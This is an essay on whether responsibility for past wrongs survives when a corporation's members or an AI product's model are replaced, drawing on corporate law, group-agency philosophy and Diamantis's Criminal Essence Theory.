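# Responsibility for Past Wrongs When a Corporation's Members or an AI System's Model Have Been Replaced

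## What it means to answer for a wrong after everyone or everything has changed

A corporation can continue after all its members have been replaced, and an AI product can keep its name after its developer has replaced the software inside. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who or what should answer for a wrong committed before such a change. They have debated the question for centuries in the case of corporations, but for only a few years in the case of AI systems.

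Suppose a town sues a dye company over arsenic. In 1938 the company's managers had workers bury waste beside the town's wells, although the works chemist had warned them in writing. The managers, the workers and the chemist are all dead. The company's oldest employee was born in 1961, its shares have changed hands many times, and it now makes packaging under a new name. Its lawyers reply that nobody now at the company had any part in burying the waste.

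Suppose a software firm offers a health assistant called Wren. In March a user asks Wren whether two medicines are safe together. Wren answers that they are, and the user ends up in hospital. In June the firm replaces the language model behind Wren with a newer one. When the user complains in September, Wren still has the same name and friendly manner, but it now gives the correct warning about the two medicines. The firm replies that the model that made the mistake is no longer in service.

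### The corporation as a legal person and as a group agent

The dye company's reply is weaker in law than it sounds, because a registered company is a person separate from the people in it. "Person" here means only something that can own property, owe money, make contracts, sue and be sued. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a company becomes such a person on registration, distinct from its owners (the "members") and its directors. Section 16 defines the company as its first subscribers "together with such other persons as may from time to time become members", so the definition allows for changes of ownership from the start. Under section 81, a company that changes its name keeps all its rights and obligations, and lawsuits by or against it continue.

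American law also treats a corporation as the same entity when its members change. The Delaware Code, which governs many of the largest US companies, gives every corporation "perpetual succession by its corporate name" unless its founding certificate limits how long it lasts. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, an 1819 Supreme Court case about a college's charter, Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" and said that one of its properties is that a long succession of people counts as the same.

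A company's money is also separate from its shareholders' money. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains the two rules behind this separation. Limited liability protects the shareholders' personal money if the company goes bankrupt, and entity shielding protects the company's money if a shareholder goes bankrupt. If the town wins, the company pays from its own funds. Today's shareholders may see their shares lose value, but they do not personally owe the town anything.

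All this settles whom the town can sue, but not whether the company deserves blame, since even an empty shell with no staff or plans can be a legal person. Philosophers usually reserve blame for things that act on their own aims and judgements, and they call an organisation that does so a group agent. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) gives firms, courts, churches, universities and states as examples. A crowd of pedestrians is not a group agent, even if its movements cause a fatal crush, because the crowd as a whole doesn't form goals or make decisions.

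Peter French, an influential defender of corporate responsibility, located a corporation's agency in its "internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of posts and levels and rules for telling corporate decisions from the private decisions of the people who hold those posts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that French thought a corporation keeps its identity when its members change because this structure can stay in place.

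Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that any agent needs states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and a capacity to act on the two together. They argue that a well-organised company can have all three. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) summarises their formal results on how groups combine opinions. According to these results, a rational group's view on an issue is not in general a simple function of its members' views on that issue, such as the majority view. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view.

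Many philosophers reject collective responsibility. H. D. Lewis called it "barbarous" in 1948, and Jan Narveson argued that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out both positions. If Lewis and Narveson are right, only the managers, who are now dead, were to blame for the arsenic. But the town mainly wants clean wells and compensation, and it is not obvious that either depends on blame.

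### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that "responsible" covers several different relations. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme into four: causing something, having duties that come with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counts six. How finely to cut depends on the job in hand, and disputes about old wrongs mostly turn on these four:

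- A body is *blameworthy* if it deserves blame for the act.
- It is *liable to punishment* if a court or regulator may penalise it for the act, for instance with a fine or the loss of a licence.
- It is *bound to repair* if it owes the victims compensation, restoration or an apology.
- It is *charged with prevention* if it has to make sure that the harm does not happen again.

Blame is the most demanding of these. For List, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them, has the information it needs to do so (or reasonable access to it), and has real control over what it chooses. Remedying a harm and preventing its return can require much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as "forward looking" responsibility, which need not involve blame, and one proposal assigns it to whoever is most capable of preventing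 the harm.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a standard example in this literature of how one sense of responsibility can apply without another. The ship sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards; in a phrase that List quotes, it was infected from top to bottom "with the disease of sloppiness". The company was therefore a good candidate for blame, but the courts held nobody legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths, because the law required a liable individual and the sloppiness belonged to the organisation.

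If a new operator had taken over the ships a week later, it would have deserved neither blame nor punishment for the sinking, but it would have had to change the procedures before the next sailing. It is much harder to say whether the new operator should also have paid the bereaved, and the answer does not follow from judgments about blame or prevention.

List calls a shortfall like the one after the sinking a "responsibility gap". Although List thinks companies can be blameworthy, he warns against inferring that a company is to blame just from the fact that such gaps are bad. It may be an unfortunate fact about morality that there is sometimes less blame to hand out than the harm seems to call for. One has to show separately that the company meets the conditions for blame.

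People who doubt that a group can be blamed can still hold that a company should pay. Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, holds that moral responsibility for corporate harm falls on the individuals who took part in making, carrying out or overseeing the policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velasquez still supports making the corporation liable so that victims are compensated, or when no individual is left to punish. On that view, the dye company could owe the town a great deal of money without being morally guilty.

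Wren, by contrast, cannot owe damages or stand trial because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. List, however, tentatively argues that some AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible agents in the way companies are. For now, the user's claim has to be against the software firm or some other person or company. How replacing the model affects that claim depends a good deal on what "replacement" means.

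### What an AI system is made of

Wren is a product with several parts. The central one is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers. The developer sets these numbers by training. The program predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. These steps are repeated an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

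The wrong answer about the two medicines came from the model's weights as a whole, together with the text it was given. No programmer wrote that answer, so there is usually no single faulty line for an engineer to delete.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the firm places ahead of the user's messages. The firm uses it to name the assistant Wren, make it friendly, and have it send anyone with chest pain to a doctor. The firm can rewrite the prompt in a few minutes without changing the model's weights. It can also connect the model to tools, such as a search of a drug database, and give it a memory. The simplest kind of memory is a file of notes from earlier conversations that ordinary software adds to the model's input. There may also be safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now layer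 safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

If the firm wants to change the model itself, it has several options.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from the existing weights, usually on a fairly small set of chosen examples. The firm might collect a few thousand correct answers about drug interactions and train Wren's model on those. The new weights are adjusted versions of the ones that produced the mistake.

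*Retraining* means training a model again on new or refreshed data. If it starts from the existing weights, it differs from fine-tuning mainly in scale. A developer can also start from scratch with random weights, so that none of the old ones carry over, though the data and methods may be nearly the same as before.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns to answer as the old one did without receiving a copy of its weights. The two models may differ in size and design and may belong to different companies.

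A *successor model* is a different model that the firm offers in place of an earlier one, often under the same product name. The term describes the model's commercial role and doesn't mean that it was built from the earlier one. Wren's new model could be a fine-tuned version of the old one, a model distilled from it, a model trained from scratch, or one licensed from a competitor. When the firm tells the user that it has replaced the model, the user has no easy way to find out which of these is true.

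### What can change, and what stays

| | What can change | How it usually happens | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Staff | People join and leave, mostly a few at a time | The legal person, its rules, assets and debts |
| Corporation | Owners | Shareholders sell their shares | The legal person, the staff, the business |
| Corporation | Managers and directors | The board or the shareholders appoint new ones | The legal person, most staff, most routines |
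| Corporation | Rules and procedures | The board or management rewrites them | The legal person, the people |
| Corporation | Name | The company registers a new one | All rights and obligations |
| AI system | Weights | The developer fine-tunes, retrains or swaps the model | The product name, prompt, tools and memory |
| AI system | System prompt | The firm edits a text | The weights |
| AI system | Tools | The firm connects or removes them | The weights and the prompt |
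| AI system | Memory | The user or the firm edits, wipes or transfers the file | The weights and the prompt |
| AI system | Name | The firm relabels the product | Everything else, or nothing |

The legal person on the register is the one part of a corporation that stays the same through all its ordinary changes. The dye company could replace its staff, owners, rules and name in the same year, and its creditors would still know whom to pursue. An AI system has no such entry, only a product name that its owner can reassign at will. "Wren" could refer to one set of weights on Monday and an unrelated set on Tuesday.

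The pace of replacement also differs. People in a company generally overlap, so experienced staff teach new staff how things are done, whereas a firm can switch every user of an assistant to a new model overnight. But the firm can also store the old weights and run them again, or run thousands of copies of the old and new models side by side, while nobody can bring back the managers of 1938 to ask what they knew.

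Another difference, as List points out, is that human beings make up a group agent but typically only design an AI system and put it to work. If every engineer at the software firm resigned, the firm would change a great deal, but Wren would not change at all.

The two kinds are less distinct than they look in the table. List suggests that a group agent is a sort of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that replaces all its members, including managers, with computers that plan and make decisions. He thought this would hardly affect the firm's operations. Even with no people in it, the firm would have assets, debts and a history of acts like any other.

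The town and the user both face two questions. The first is whether the thing they are now complaining to is the same agent that did the harm. This matters a great deal if they want punishment, because criminal justice is supposed to punish the agent that committed the crime. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, introduces work by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who argues that mergers and spin-offs make that agent hard to identify even among ordinary companies. If the agent is not the same, the second question is whether the obligation passes to the newcomer anyway, perhaps because it took over the business or still holds the gains from the wrong.

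## How a corporation can stay the same agent when all its members have gone

Suppose the dye company had 1,000 staff in 1938 and lost a random 15% of its workforce every year. The proportion of the 1938 staff still there after *t* years would be 0.85 to the power *t*, which is about 20% after 10 years, 4% after 20 and under 1%, or about eight people, after 30. After 43 years the expected number falls below one. Real departures are less random, since new recruits tend to leave soonest and everybody eventually retires, but a more realistic model would only change the dates.

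The company's procedures could stay the same through all this. A clerk in 1968 might fill in the same order form as a clerk in 1938, send it to the same office and wait for a signature from someone with the same job title.

*Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis 2019) applies the Ship of Theseus, a long-standing philosophical puzzle about identity, to corporations. Theseus's crew replace each plank, sail and nail as it wears out, until no original part is left. Meanwhile, an admirer collects the discarded parts and reassembles them into a second ship. People disagree about which of the two ships, if either, is the original.

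The company version seems easier. If the dyers, drivers and clerks who had left by 1960 opened a rival dye works together, the rival might have hundreds of the company's 1938 staff, while the company itself would have about 28. It would still be odd to make the rival pay for the arsenic. A company seems to be more an arrangement that different people can fill than a particular group of people.

In *The Identity of Social Groups*, Fine (2020) takes groups and organisations to be the same general kind of thing as material objects, so replacing an organisation's members need be no more puzzling than replacing a ship's planks. In *States’ culpability through time*, Collins (2024) compares an organisation's structure to a recipe that specifies how people must relate to one another for the organisation to exist. On this view, the organisation is the people arranged in that way, and a state can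 survive the death and replacement of everyone in it over a century, just as a table survives the replacement of a leg.

But the dye company has also changed its rules and its line of business, so an account of its identity over time has to explain which changes matter.

### What has to last

The simplest answer is that the corporation remains the same legal entity on the company register. Hull (2023), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility*, divides a working corporation into a legal entity that owns the assets and debts, the people who have contracts with it, and the roles and relationships that connect them. On this account, only the legal entity has to last. It also keeps its money when shareholders leave, because they can sell their shares but can't demand their investment back from the company. Hull calls this asset lock-in.

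Registration can also end abruptly when a US state revokes a corporation's charter. Diamantis (2022) points out in *Corporate Identity* that a state can "kill" a corporation this way, which extinguishes its criminal liability.

But the register is a poor guide to blame. A board could sell the works, dismiss everyone, keep the registration and use it years later to run a chain of cafés. Or it could dissolve the company and register a new one a few days later with the same people, buildings and habits. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, regards legal status as irrelevant to whether a corporation is a moral agent. Similarly, Collins sees no reason to let international law settle what states are to blame for, since philosophers don't let the law settle what human beings are to blame for.

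Peter French argued that a corporation stays the same agent through its internal decision structure, which includes its posts and rules. For an act to be corporate, he thought, it had to carry out a corporate policy as well as follow the rules. French (2017) later treated responsibility for a past act as a matter of degree in *The diachronic moral responsibility of firms*. In the passage that Collins quotes, responsibility depends on how far, and in what way, the company's present policies and procedures are causally connected to those behind the act.

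One could instead look to what the procedures produce. For List and Pettit, this is a reasonably coherent set of aims and judgements. Hess calls such a set a "rational point of view", and counts as members those whose actions regularly shape it and are shaped by it. She also thinks a company can form commitments that no meeting approved. For example, several departments might each respond to the cost of pollution in their own way until the company has a habit of cleaner production.

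A corporation's procedures and aims can change independently. A company could keep the same organizational chart and forms for thirty years while its aims gradually became quite different, or it could rewrite the chart because the old one was hindering the aims it still had.

A fourth account explains the corporation's persistence by the links between its members. Kribbe's *Corporate Personality* starts from a view of human beings that goes back to Locke and Hume. On this view, a person's life is a series of psychological stages, each with its beliefs, desires and memories and each causally tied to the next, with no deep, indivisible self underneath. Derek Parfit described this as an overlapping chain. A woman of fifty may share few memories or desires with the girl she was at five, but the five-year-old was closely connected to the six-year-old, and so on up to fifty.

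Kribbe argues that people in an association can be connected in roughly the way the stages of one person's life are, by sharing intentions and recognising obligations to each other. In the turnover example, each year's staff includes 85% of the previous year's. If existing staff teach recruits what the company is trying to do, and the recruits treat its earlier promises as binding on them, a chain of these connections can run from 1938 to the present, even though nobody on the 1938 staff ever met anyone on today's.

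Most of this work is about what a corporate agent is, and less of it is about how long one lasts. Lambrecht, in *Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability*, finds no developed literature on the identity of collective agents. The following implications are therefore partly extrapolation.

| What has to last | Rebranding | Takeover | Gradual change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
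| Registration | No effect | Same company if the buyer just acquires its shares; a merger may end its registration | No effect |
| Decision procedures | No effect | Same agent at first; doubtful once the buyer installs its own procedures | Same agent if it makes the change through its procedures |
| Aims and judgements | No effect unless the aims change too | Doubtful if the buyer imposes its own aims | Depends on whether the new aims grew out of the old |
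| Chain of members with shared intentions | No effect | Same agent if enough staff stay and pass on their commitments | Same agent if each generation overlaps with the next |

Changing its name does not help the dye company escape responsibility on any of these accounts. Whether it survived the move from dyes to packaging more plausibly depends on whether it got there by its own decisions, each of which made some sense given its aims at the time, than on whether it kept the same purpose. French said that every for-profit corporation has a purpose, such as making cars or breakfast cereals. If a corporation had to keep its purpose to survive, the company that buried the waste would have ceased to exist. That is hard to believe, since a chemist who retrains as a baker still did whatever she did as a chemist.

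A takeover can fail that test. Hess holds that a belief imposed on a company in violation of its own commitments is not really the company's belief, and compares this to brainwashing or hypnosis. She also thinks sudden change from the top is rare, because new chief executives have to work with the commitments and structures already in place. So a company would usually remain the same agent under a new chief executive, but it might not if a buyer replaced its managers, rules and aims in a month, even if the company register showed no change.

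### Splitting and merging

Suppose that in 2005 the dye company split equally into two new companies, Packaging and Pigments. Each took half the staff and assets and kept the old procedures. The two have equal claims to be the company that buried the waste, except on the registration account.

If identity means being one and the same thing, at most one of Packaging and Pigments can be the old company. Two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other, so if both were the old company, Packaging would be Pigments. But Packaging could go bankrupt while Pigments thrives, and either could sue the other, so they are two different companies.

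If a company splits evenly in two, treating either successor as the original would be arbitrary, but if neither is the original, a company could escape responsibility for its past by splitting. Mergers raise a similar problem, since two companies that were distinct before a merger can't both be identical to the single company that results. Human beings don't divide or fuse, so criminal courts rarely face this problem when the defendant is a person, but Diamantis says it is routine for corporations.

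Some philosophers respond with four-dimensionalism, the view that things extend through time much as roads extend through space. Two roads can share a stretch of tarmac and then diverge. Similarly, Packaging and Pigments could be two companies that shared all their stages until 2005. On this view, no single company had to be identical to both, because there were two all along. Both buried the waste, so neither can shift the blame to the other.

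This view leads to an odd way of counting companies. It implies that two companies were burying waste in 1938, with the same managers and equipment, and that there were two only because of something a board did 67 years later. After a merger, Diamantis counts up to three entities on a single path: the two original companies and the composite. He considers this a minor drawback.

Collins raises a more serious problem, which is that a four-dimensionalist still has to say which later stages belong with which earlier ones for the purposes of blame. If Packaging had merely rented a shed from the dye company, it would not have been part of the company that buried the waste. A four-dimensionalist can't explain why by describing paths through time, and has to appeal to procedures, aims or members instead.

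Collins prefers to drop the identity requirement. On her "descent" view, a present state inherits culpability for an old wrong to the extent that its central features, such as its structures, values and attitudes, developed from the features that led to the wrong. The state must also endorse those features now, which it can do just by leaving them in place when it could change them. The arrangements in force at the time must also have allowed each step of the development. Her main example is Australia, whose constitution the British parliament passed in 1900. She tentatively concludes that Australia is culpable for Britain's invasion of the continent, even though the Australian state did not exist when the invasion began.

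This view handles splits well. If Pigments had taken over the old works and its way of dealing with waste, while Packaging had grown out of a design studio that the company bought in 1990, Pigments would inherit much more of the blame. Collins developed the view for states, but companies usually divide by formal resolution, so it should be easier to trace whether each step followed the rules for a company than for a state.

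This view does mean blaming one body for what another did. Diamantis calls the opposite rule, that whoever committed the crime and nobody else should be punished for it, the "identity principle". Collins replies that this rule is appealing because it fits human beings, who don't split. That reply is fair for apology and repair, but less comfortable in a criminal court, where the ban on punishing one party for another's crime is one of a defendant's main protections. For debts, successor liability can make a new company pay without the law having to decide whether it is the old one.

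### Losing and regaining the capacity for moral judgement

A company can also change so that it stops being a moral agent for a while. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan, 2023) describes three ways a group might do this to itself. It could ban moral considerations from its agenda. It could reorganise so that the evidence its staff gather no longer reaches the people who decide. Or it could hand all ethical questions to a unit with no power over what the group does, as an intelligence agency might to keep privacy concerns from limiting its work. De Haan argues that a ruthless culture would not be enough, because members could still raise moral objections, even if they lost their jobs for doing so.

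If only moral agents can be responsible, a company might reorganise itself in one of these ways, do something terrible and escape blame. De Haan responds by comparing the company to a man who hypnotises himself into robbing a bank and shoots a teller during the robbery. Reasoning with him is pointless while he is hypnotised, but once he comes round, people would rightly blame him for the killing because he put himself in that state. A company likewise has a duty to look after its capacity for moral judgement, so if it loses that capacity and later regains it, it becomes responsible for what it did in between. De Haan thinks no such loss has to be permanent, since people can always rewrite a company's rules.

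Lambrecht replies by adding a condition, the "Attributability Proviso". The later group is responsible only if it has regained moral capacity and the original act of disabling itself is still attributable to it. The bank robber who wakes up is plainly the man who hypnotised himself, but a company that has been through two reorganisations may have lost members, procedures and aims, and might now be a competent moral agent with no more connection to the earlier decision than a stranger has.

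Responsibility may not always require attributability, since people are sometimes responsible for what others do when they could foresee it. But Lambrecht argues that a later group cannot foresee the past, so it would still need some other connection to the act. Holding the earlier, vanished group responsible instead would let a company do wrong, transform itself and announce that the culprit no longer exists, which is the loophole de Haan set out to close.

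Lambrecht seems to be right about this, but he leaves open what makes an old act attributable to a changed group. If registration is enough, old acts will be attributable to almost every reorganised company. If the procedures have to stay similar, attribution will often fail, because the change of procedures removed the company's moral capacity. Requiring only that the company itself decided on each change would close most of the loophole, since a company that deliberately removes its own moral capacity meets that requirement.

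### The cost to people who had no part in it

Even if the dye company is the same agent, the people who work there now did nothing to the town's wells. Carnes (2019), in *Historic Injustice, Collective Agency, and Compensatory Duties*, states the objection for historic wrongs such as slavery. The objection is that only the guilty can owe compensation for such a wrong, and nobody now alive is guilty, so nobody owes anything.

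Carnes accepts that only the guilty owe compensation but denies that all the guilty have gone. A state that is a group agent may still exist and have a duty that none of its citizens shares. Collins notes that when the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd apologised in 2008 for the forced removal of Indigenous children, he was delivering the state's apology and not confessing to anything himself.

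Carrying out the duty may still leave the newcomers worse off, but Carnes distinguishes this from giving them a share of the duty. If a careless driver has to compensate the person he injured, his family will have less money, but they had no right to money that he owed to someone else. Carnes thinks a special reparations tax would wrongly pass the duty on to innocent citizens, but that the state could avoid this by paying out of revenue it already has a right to, perhaps by delaying a road or cutting military aid.

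The argument works at least as well for companies, since the dye company's shareholders have no claim to money it owes the town. Payment may be harder on the staff. Carnes makes an exception where innocent people would lose what they need for a minimally decent life, and accepts that victims may then get only part of what they are due. If full payment would close the factory, the town might have to take instalments.

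This reply doesn't answer somewho denies that any agent has survived. The book chapter *The Apparent Autonomy of Singular Group Agents* explains statements about what a group does as its membership changes by referring only to the people who are members at each time. If a company's history is only the history of its members, the agents who buried the waste are dead. The town would then have to base its claim on the company's legal debts or on the gains the company still holds. Carnes also concedes that some states may no longer be the agents they were, and mentions Turkey and the Armenian genocide as a possible case.

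Carnes's argument is about compensation and is weaker as a defence of punishment. Compensation goes to people who have a right to it, and the loss to everyone else is a side effect. A punitive fine is supposed to hurt the offender. Prison hurts the prisoner as well as the prisoner's family, but it is doubtful that a company can suffer at all. If it can't, only today's shareholders and staff feel the fine, and after eighty years of turnover none of them had anything to do with the wells.

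## Whether blame lasts only as long as the fault that caused the wrong

Suppose the dye company is still the same agent that buried the waste, but has since fixed what went wrong. In 1938 the managers could ignore the works chemist's warning because the chemist had no power over production. In 1975 the board appointed a safety officer who has to approve all waste disposal and can stop production. It is not obvious whether the company still deserves blame, or a fine, for what it did in 1938.

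Some philosophers think that blame lasts as long as the agent does, while others think that blame can fade as the agent changes, even if the agent is still the same one. Diamantis proposes that, for the purposes of criminal law, a company that removes the fault behind its crime becomes a different company, so the one that committed the crime no longer exists.

### Permanent blame and fading blame

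Many philosophers assume that blame is permanent. Joel Feinberg compared moral responsibility to an ideal record of credits and charges, on which a person can be "forever" to blame. In *Still Guilty*, Clarke defends this assumption against the argument that people can change too much to remain blameworthy. He also denies that remorse, punishment or forgiveness can end blameworthiness.

In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson think that the view that blame is permanent appeals to people partly because they confuse two claims. It will always be true that a robber was to blame on the day of the robbery, since nobody can change the past. It doesn't follow that the robber will always be to blame. Similarly, it will always be true that a champion swimmer was fast at twenty, but she may be slow at seventy.

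Khoury and Matheson base their own view on Parfit's idea of an overlapping chain. Parfit called two stages of a life "connected" if direct links such as memories or lasting beliefs join them, and "continuous" if a chain of such links joins them, even when no single link spans the whole distance. Each step in the chain must have at least half as many direct links as hold over a day in nearly everyone's life. Khoury and Matheson think blame depends on connection, which comes in degrees, unlike continuity, so blame can shrink to nothing within one life.

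Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, who at thirty is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the native people of an island. He drinks from a well there that lets him live for centuries, and his character gradually changes. By the age of 530 he has the psychology of a moral saint and no memory of the massacre. He is the same person throughout on both leading accounts of personal identity, biological continuity and psychological continuity. But Khoury and Matheson hold that he is no longer blameworthy, because blaming someone involves attributing a flaw to them, and at 530 he no longer has that flaw.

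A defender of permanent blame could reply that we blame people for what they did, and Leon did carry out the massacre. The argument about flaws will persuade only someone who already thinks blame depends partly on what a person is like now.

Khoury and Matheson allow blame to drop sharply after a moral epiphany, so a murderer who had a complete change of heart on the way home might deserve very little blame by the time the police arrived. They answer the general objection that their view is too lenient by saying that people can't change their deepest beliefs and desires at will, and that a few good deeds would not be enough. This makes such cases rare, but it doesn't explain why a murderer who did change that quickly should deserve so little blame.

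In a dissertation on how blame changes over time, Hadi Fazeli argues that blameworthiness can end when wrongdoers receive the harm they deserve, and that otherwise it continues after they die. On that view, the managers of 1938 may still be blameworthy even though they are dead, and reform alone would not make anyone less blameworthy.

Khoury and Matheson write about people, and their reply about leniency is weaker for companies because a board can rewrite a rule in an afternoon, though it can't change a company's culture at will. Khoury has also suggested that the connections that count are those to the states of mind that produced the act. If the same goes for companies, the dye company's blame depends mainly on how it treats safety warnings. Keeping its name, its accounting methods and its attitude to trade unions since 1938 would not make it any more blameworthy for the arsenic.

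### Criminal Essence Theory

Diamantis also ties responsibility to the fault behind the act, but he concludes that a company that removes the fault becomes a different company. He calls the organisational trait that caused a company's crime its "criminal essence". Under his Criminal Essence Theory, a company today is the same one that committed a past crime if and only if it still has that trait.

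A court would apply the theory in two steps. It would first identify the trait that caused the crime, such as a culture of extreme sales pressure or a gap in the compliance programme (the rules, training and checks that a company uses to prevent and detect lawbreaking). It would then ask whether any present company has that trait and got it from the original company by an unbroken causal route. Any company that meets both conditions is the criminal, so there may be more than one, or none.

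*Staff turnover* seldom changes how a company behaves, Diamantis argues, citing research in organisational science that finds new recruits adapt to a company's procedures and culture. Replacing a large group at once might make deeper changes possible. He also allows that, in rare cases, one person's influence caused the misconduct and firing that person is enough.

Under this exception, how long the guilty dye company existed depends on what caused the pollution. If the cause was one reckless works manager, the guilty company ceased to exist when he retired, but if it was the chemist's lack of power, that company survived until 1975. The written warning shows that the managers knew about the danger, but a court couldn't tell from it which explanation is right.

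In a spin-off, guilt passes to every company that inherits the fault. Suppose a company whose board never appointed a safety officer split into Packaging and Pigments in 2005. If Pigments kept the old way of handling waste and Packaging wrote new rules, only Pigments is the company that committed the crime. If both kept the old way, both are the company that committed it.

After *a merger*, the criminal may or may not still exist. If the dye company merged with a drug manufacturer and adopted its much stricter safety rules, the criminal would no longer exist. If the merged company kept the dye company's habits, it would be the criminal, even though half of it came from a business with a clean record.

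### What the school experiment found

Diamantis distrusts his own intuitions about corporate identity because years of work on his theories have "poisoned" them, so he turns to psychologists' findings about how ordinary people decide whether something is still the same thing. People tend to give more weight to hidden traits that affect behaviour than to appearances. In one experiment, participants read about surgery on a man called Jim. When surgeons gave him the brain of a woman called Marsha, 45% of participants thought he was no longer Jim, compared with 15% when surgeons only made him look like her.

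His most important evidence concerns good and bad traits. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues had 640 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about the fictional Iserlohn Institute, which taught academic subjects and Nazi ideology under the Nazi regime. Some read that its "real essence" was academic and that the Nazi courses were a thin veneer, while others read the reverse. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course and kept the other.

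The participants next read about two people who disagreed over whether this was still the same institute. They showed which person they agreed with on a scale from 1 (it is still the same) to 7 (the original no longer exists).

| The institute's stated essence | What the new rector abolished | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Academic subjects | 6.00 |
| Academic subjects | Nazi ideology | 4.45 |
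| Nazi ideology | Nazi ideology | 5.46 |
| Nazi ideology | Academic subjects | 4.04 |

People were more likely to say that the original institute no longer existed if it had lost its essence, whether the change was for the better or the worse. This fits Diamantis's idea that a company with a bad essence stops being the same company when it improves.

However, the participants had read in the story what the essence was. When De Freitas and colleagues left this out, people tended to assume that the essence was good. In another of their experiments, 234 people judged a country, a band, a university, a conference or a physics paper that had become either better or worse. They rated how strongly they agreed that it was no longer the same thing, averaging 5.67 out of 7 after a change for the worse and 4.99 after a change for the better. So people saw improvement as less of a break in identity than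 decline, unless they had a reason to think that the thing's essence was bad.

Diamantis expects the bad trait to be the most noticeable thing about a company in a criminal trial. That may be true of a company set up to commit fraud, but jurors might see the dye company as a decent manufacturer that once did something terrible. They might then think the safety officer made the company more like its true self. None of the experiments put people in the position of a jury.

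The school experiment is also weaker evidence about staff turnover than Diamantis suggests. He writes that neutral changes, "like turnover in administration", did not have the same effect. But the school got a new rector in all four versions of the story, and no version changed only the rector. Even when a Nazi school became more thoroughly Nazi, the mean rating was almost exactly at the midpoint, and individual answers varied widely.

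The researchers also did not ask whether the improved school should be held responsible for what it had taught. People often say that someone is "not the same person" without meaning that a different person now owns her house and owes her debts. The researchers' wording, that the original "no longer exists", encourages a stricter reading, but it still doesn't show what people think about punishment.

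Diamantis reasonably argues for consulting the public because criminal law depends on public acceptance and loses authority if people think its verdicts are undeserved. But he also gives an example of how wrong popular ideas can be. Under English common law, people once sought justice against carts and trees that had killed someone, a practice he calls bizarre. Surveys can help predict which verdicts people will accept, but they can't establish that the company in court is the one that committed the crime.

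### Punishing only the successors that keep the fault

In *Successor Identity*, Diamantis applies the theory to American law, which generally makes every successor liable for its predecessor's crimes. He proposes punishing a successor only if it inherited the compliance weakness that caused or allowed the crime.

Diamantis gives the example of a large company that buys a small one without knowing that an employee there has committed a crime. The large company has excellent compliance rules and immediately applies them to the business it has bought. He sees no point in punishing the large company, since it couldn't have prevented the crime and has already fixed the problem.

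He also describes a bank called Fells Wargo, loosely based on Wells Fargo, that opened large numbers of accounts without its customers' permission. It then renamed itself, forced out its chief executive and sold its wealth-management division to another bank. An investigation found that the cause was a sales culture in which branch staff had to open eight accounts per customer or lose their jobs. Renaming the bank does not change that culture, and replacing one executive is unlikely to change it much. The renamed bank is therefore still liable, but the buyer of the wealth-management division is not, provided that the sales culture never spread to that division.

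The proposal is mainly about incentives. A company that investigates its own past may uncover a crime it will be liable for whatever it does next, so it may prefer not to look. If fixing the fault cancelled the punishment, the company would have a much better reason to investigate. Diamantis suggests the same could apply to companies that reform without merging or splitting, which would cover the dye company in 1975.

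He also considers treating identity as a matter of degree. A bank might fail to report large cash transactions because its tellers have poor legal training, its branches can't share information and its compliance staff don't take money laundering seriously. If its successor fixes only some of these defects, it could inherit liability in proportion to those that remain. In the simplest version, a successor with *k* of the original *n* defects would bear *k/n* of the penalty, so fixing two of the three would cut a $30 million fine to $10 million. A real court would probably have to weight the defects, since one of them may have caused most of the harm.

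This is a sensible way to set a fine, but it is hard to understand as a claim about identity. Even if a successor has a third of the old bank's defects, it can't be one third identical to the old bank. Diamantis cites Parfit for the idea that identity comes in degrees, but as Khoury and Matheson explain Parfit's view, only connection does. It would be simpler to say that the bank is still the one that broke the law, but its blame has faded and it deserves a smaller fine because it has partly reformed.

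### Can a company reform its way out of punishment?

One objection to Diamantis's proposal is that a company could commit a crime, keep the profits and then reform before anyone found out. Diamantis accepts that the proposal would somewhat weaken deterrence of companies. He replies that the authorities might discover the crime before the reform was complete, and that civil claims and restitution (paying victims back) would remain. Prosecutors could still charge the individuals responsible, and a reformed company would have less reason to hide them.

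If the threat of punishment became too weak, he adds, the law could increase the penalties. In a simple model, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of punishment times the fine is greater than the gain. If a crime brings in $10 million and the chance of punishment is one half, the fine has to be more than $20 million. If the option of reforming first cuts that chance to a quarter, the fine has to be more than $40 million. Some companies couldn't pay that much, and a larger fine would also cost innocent shareholders and staff more.

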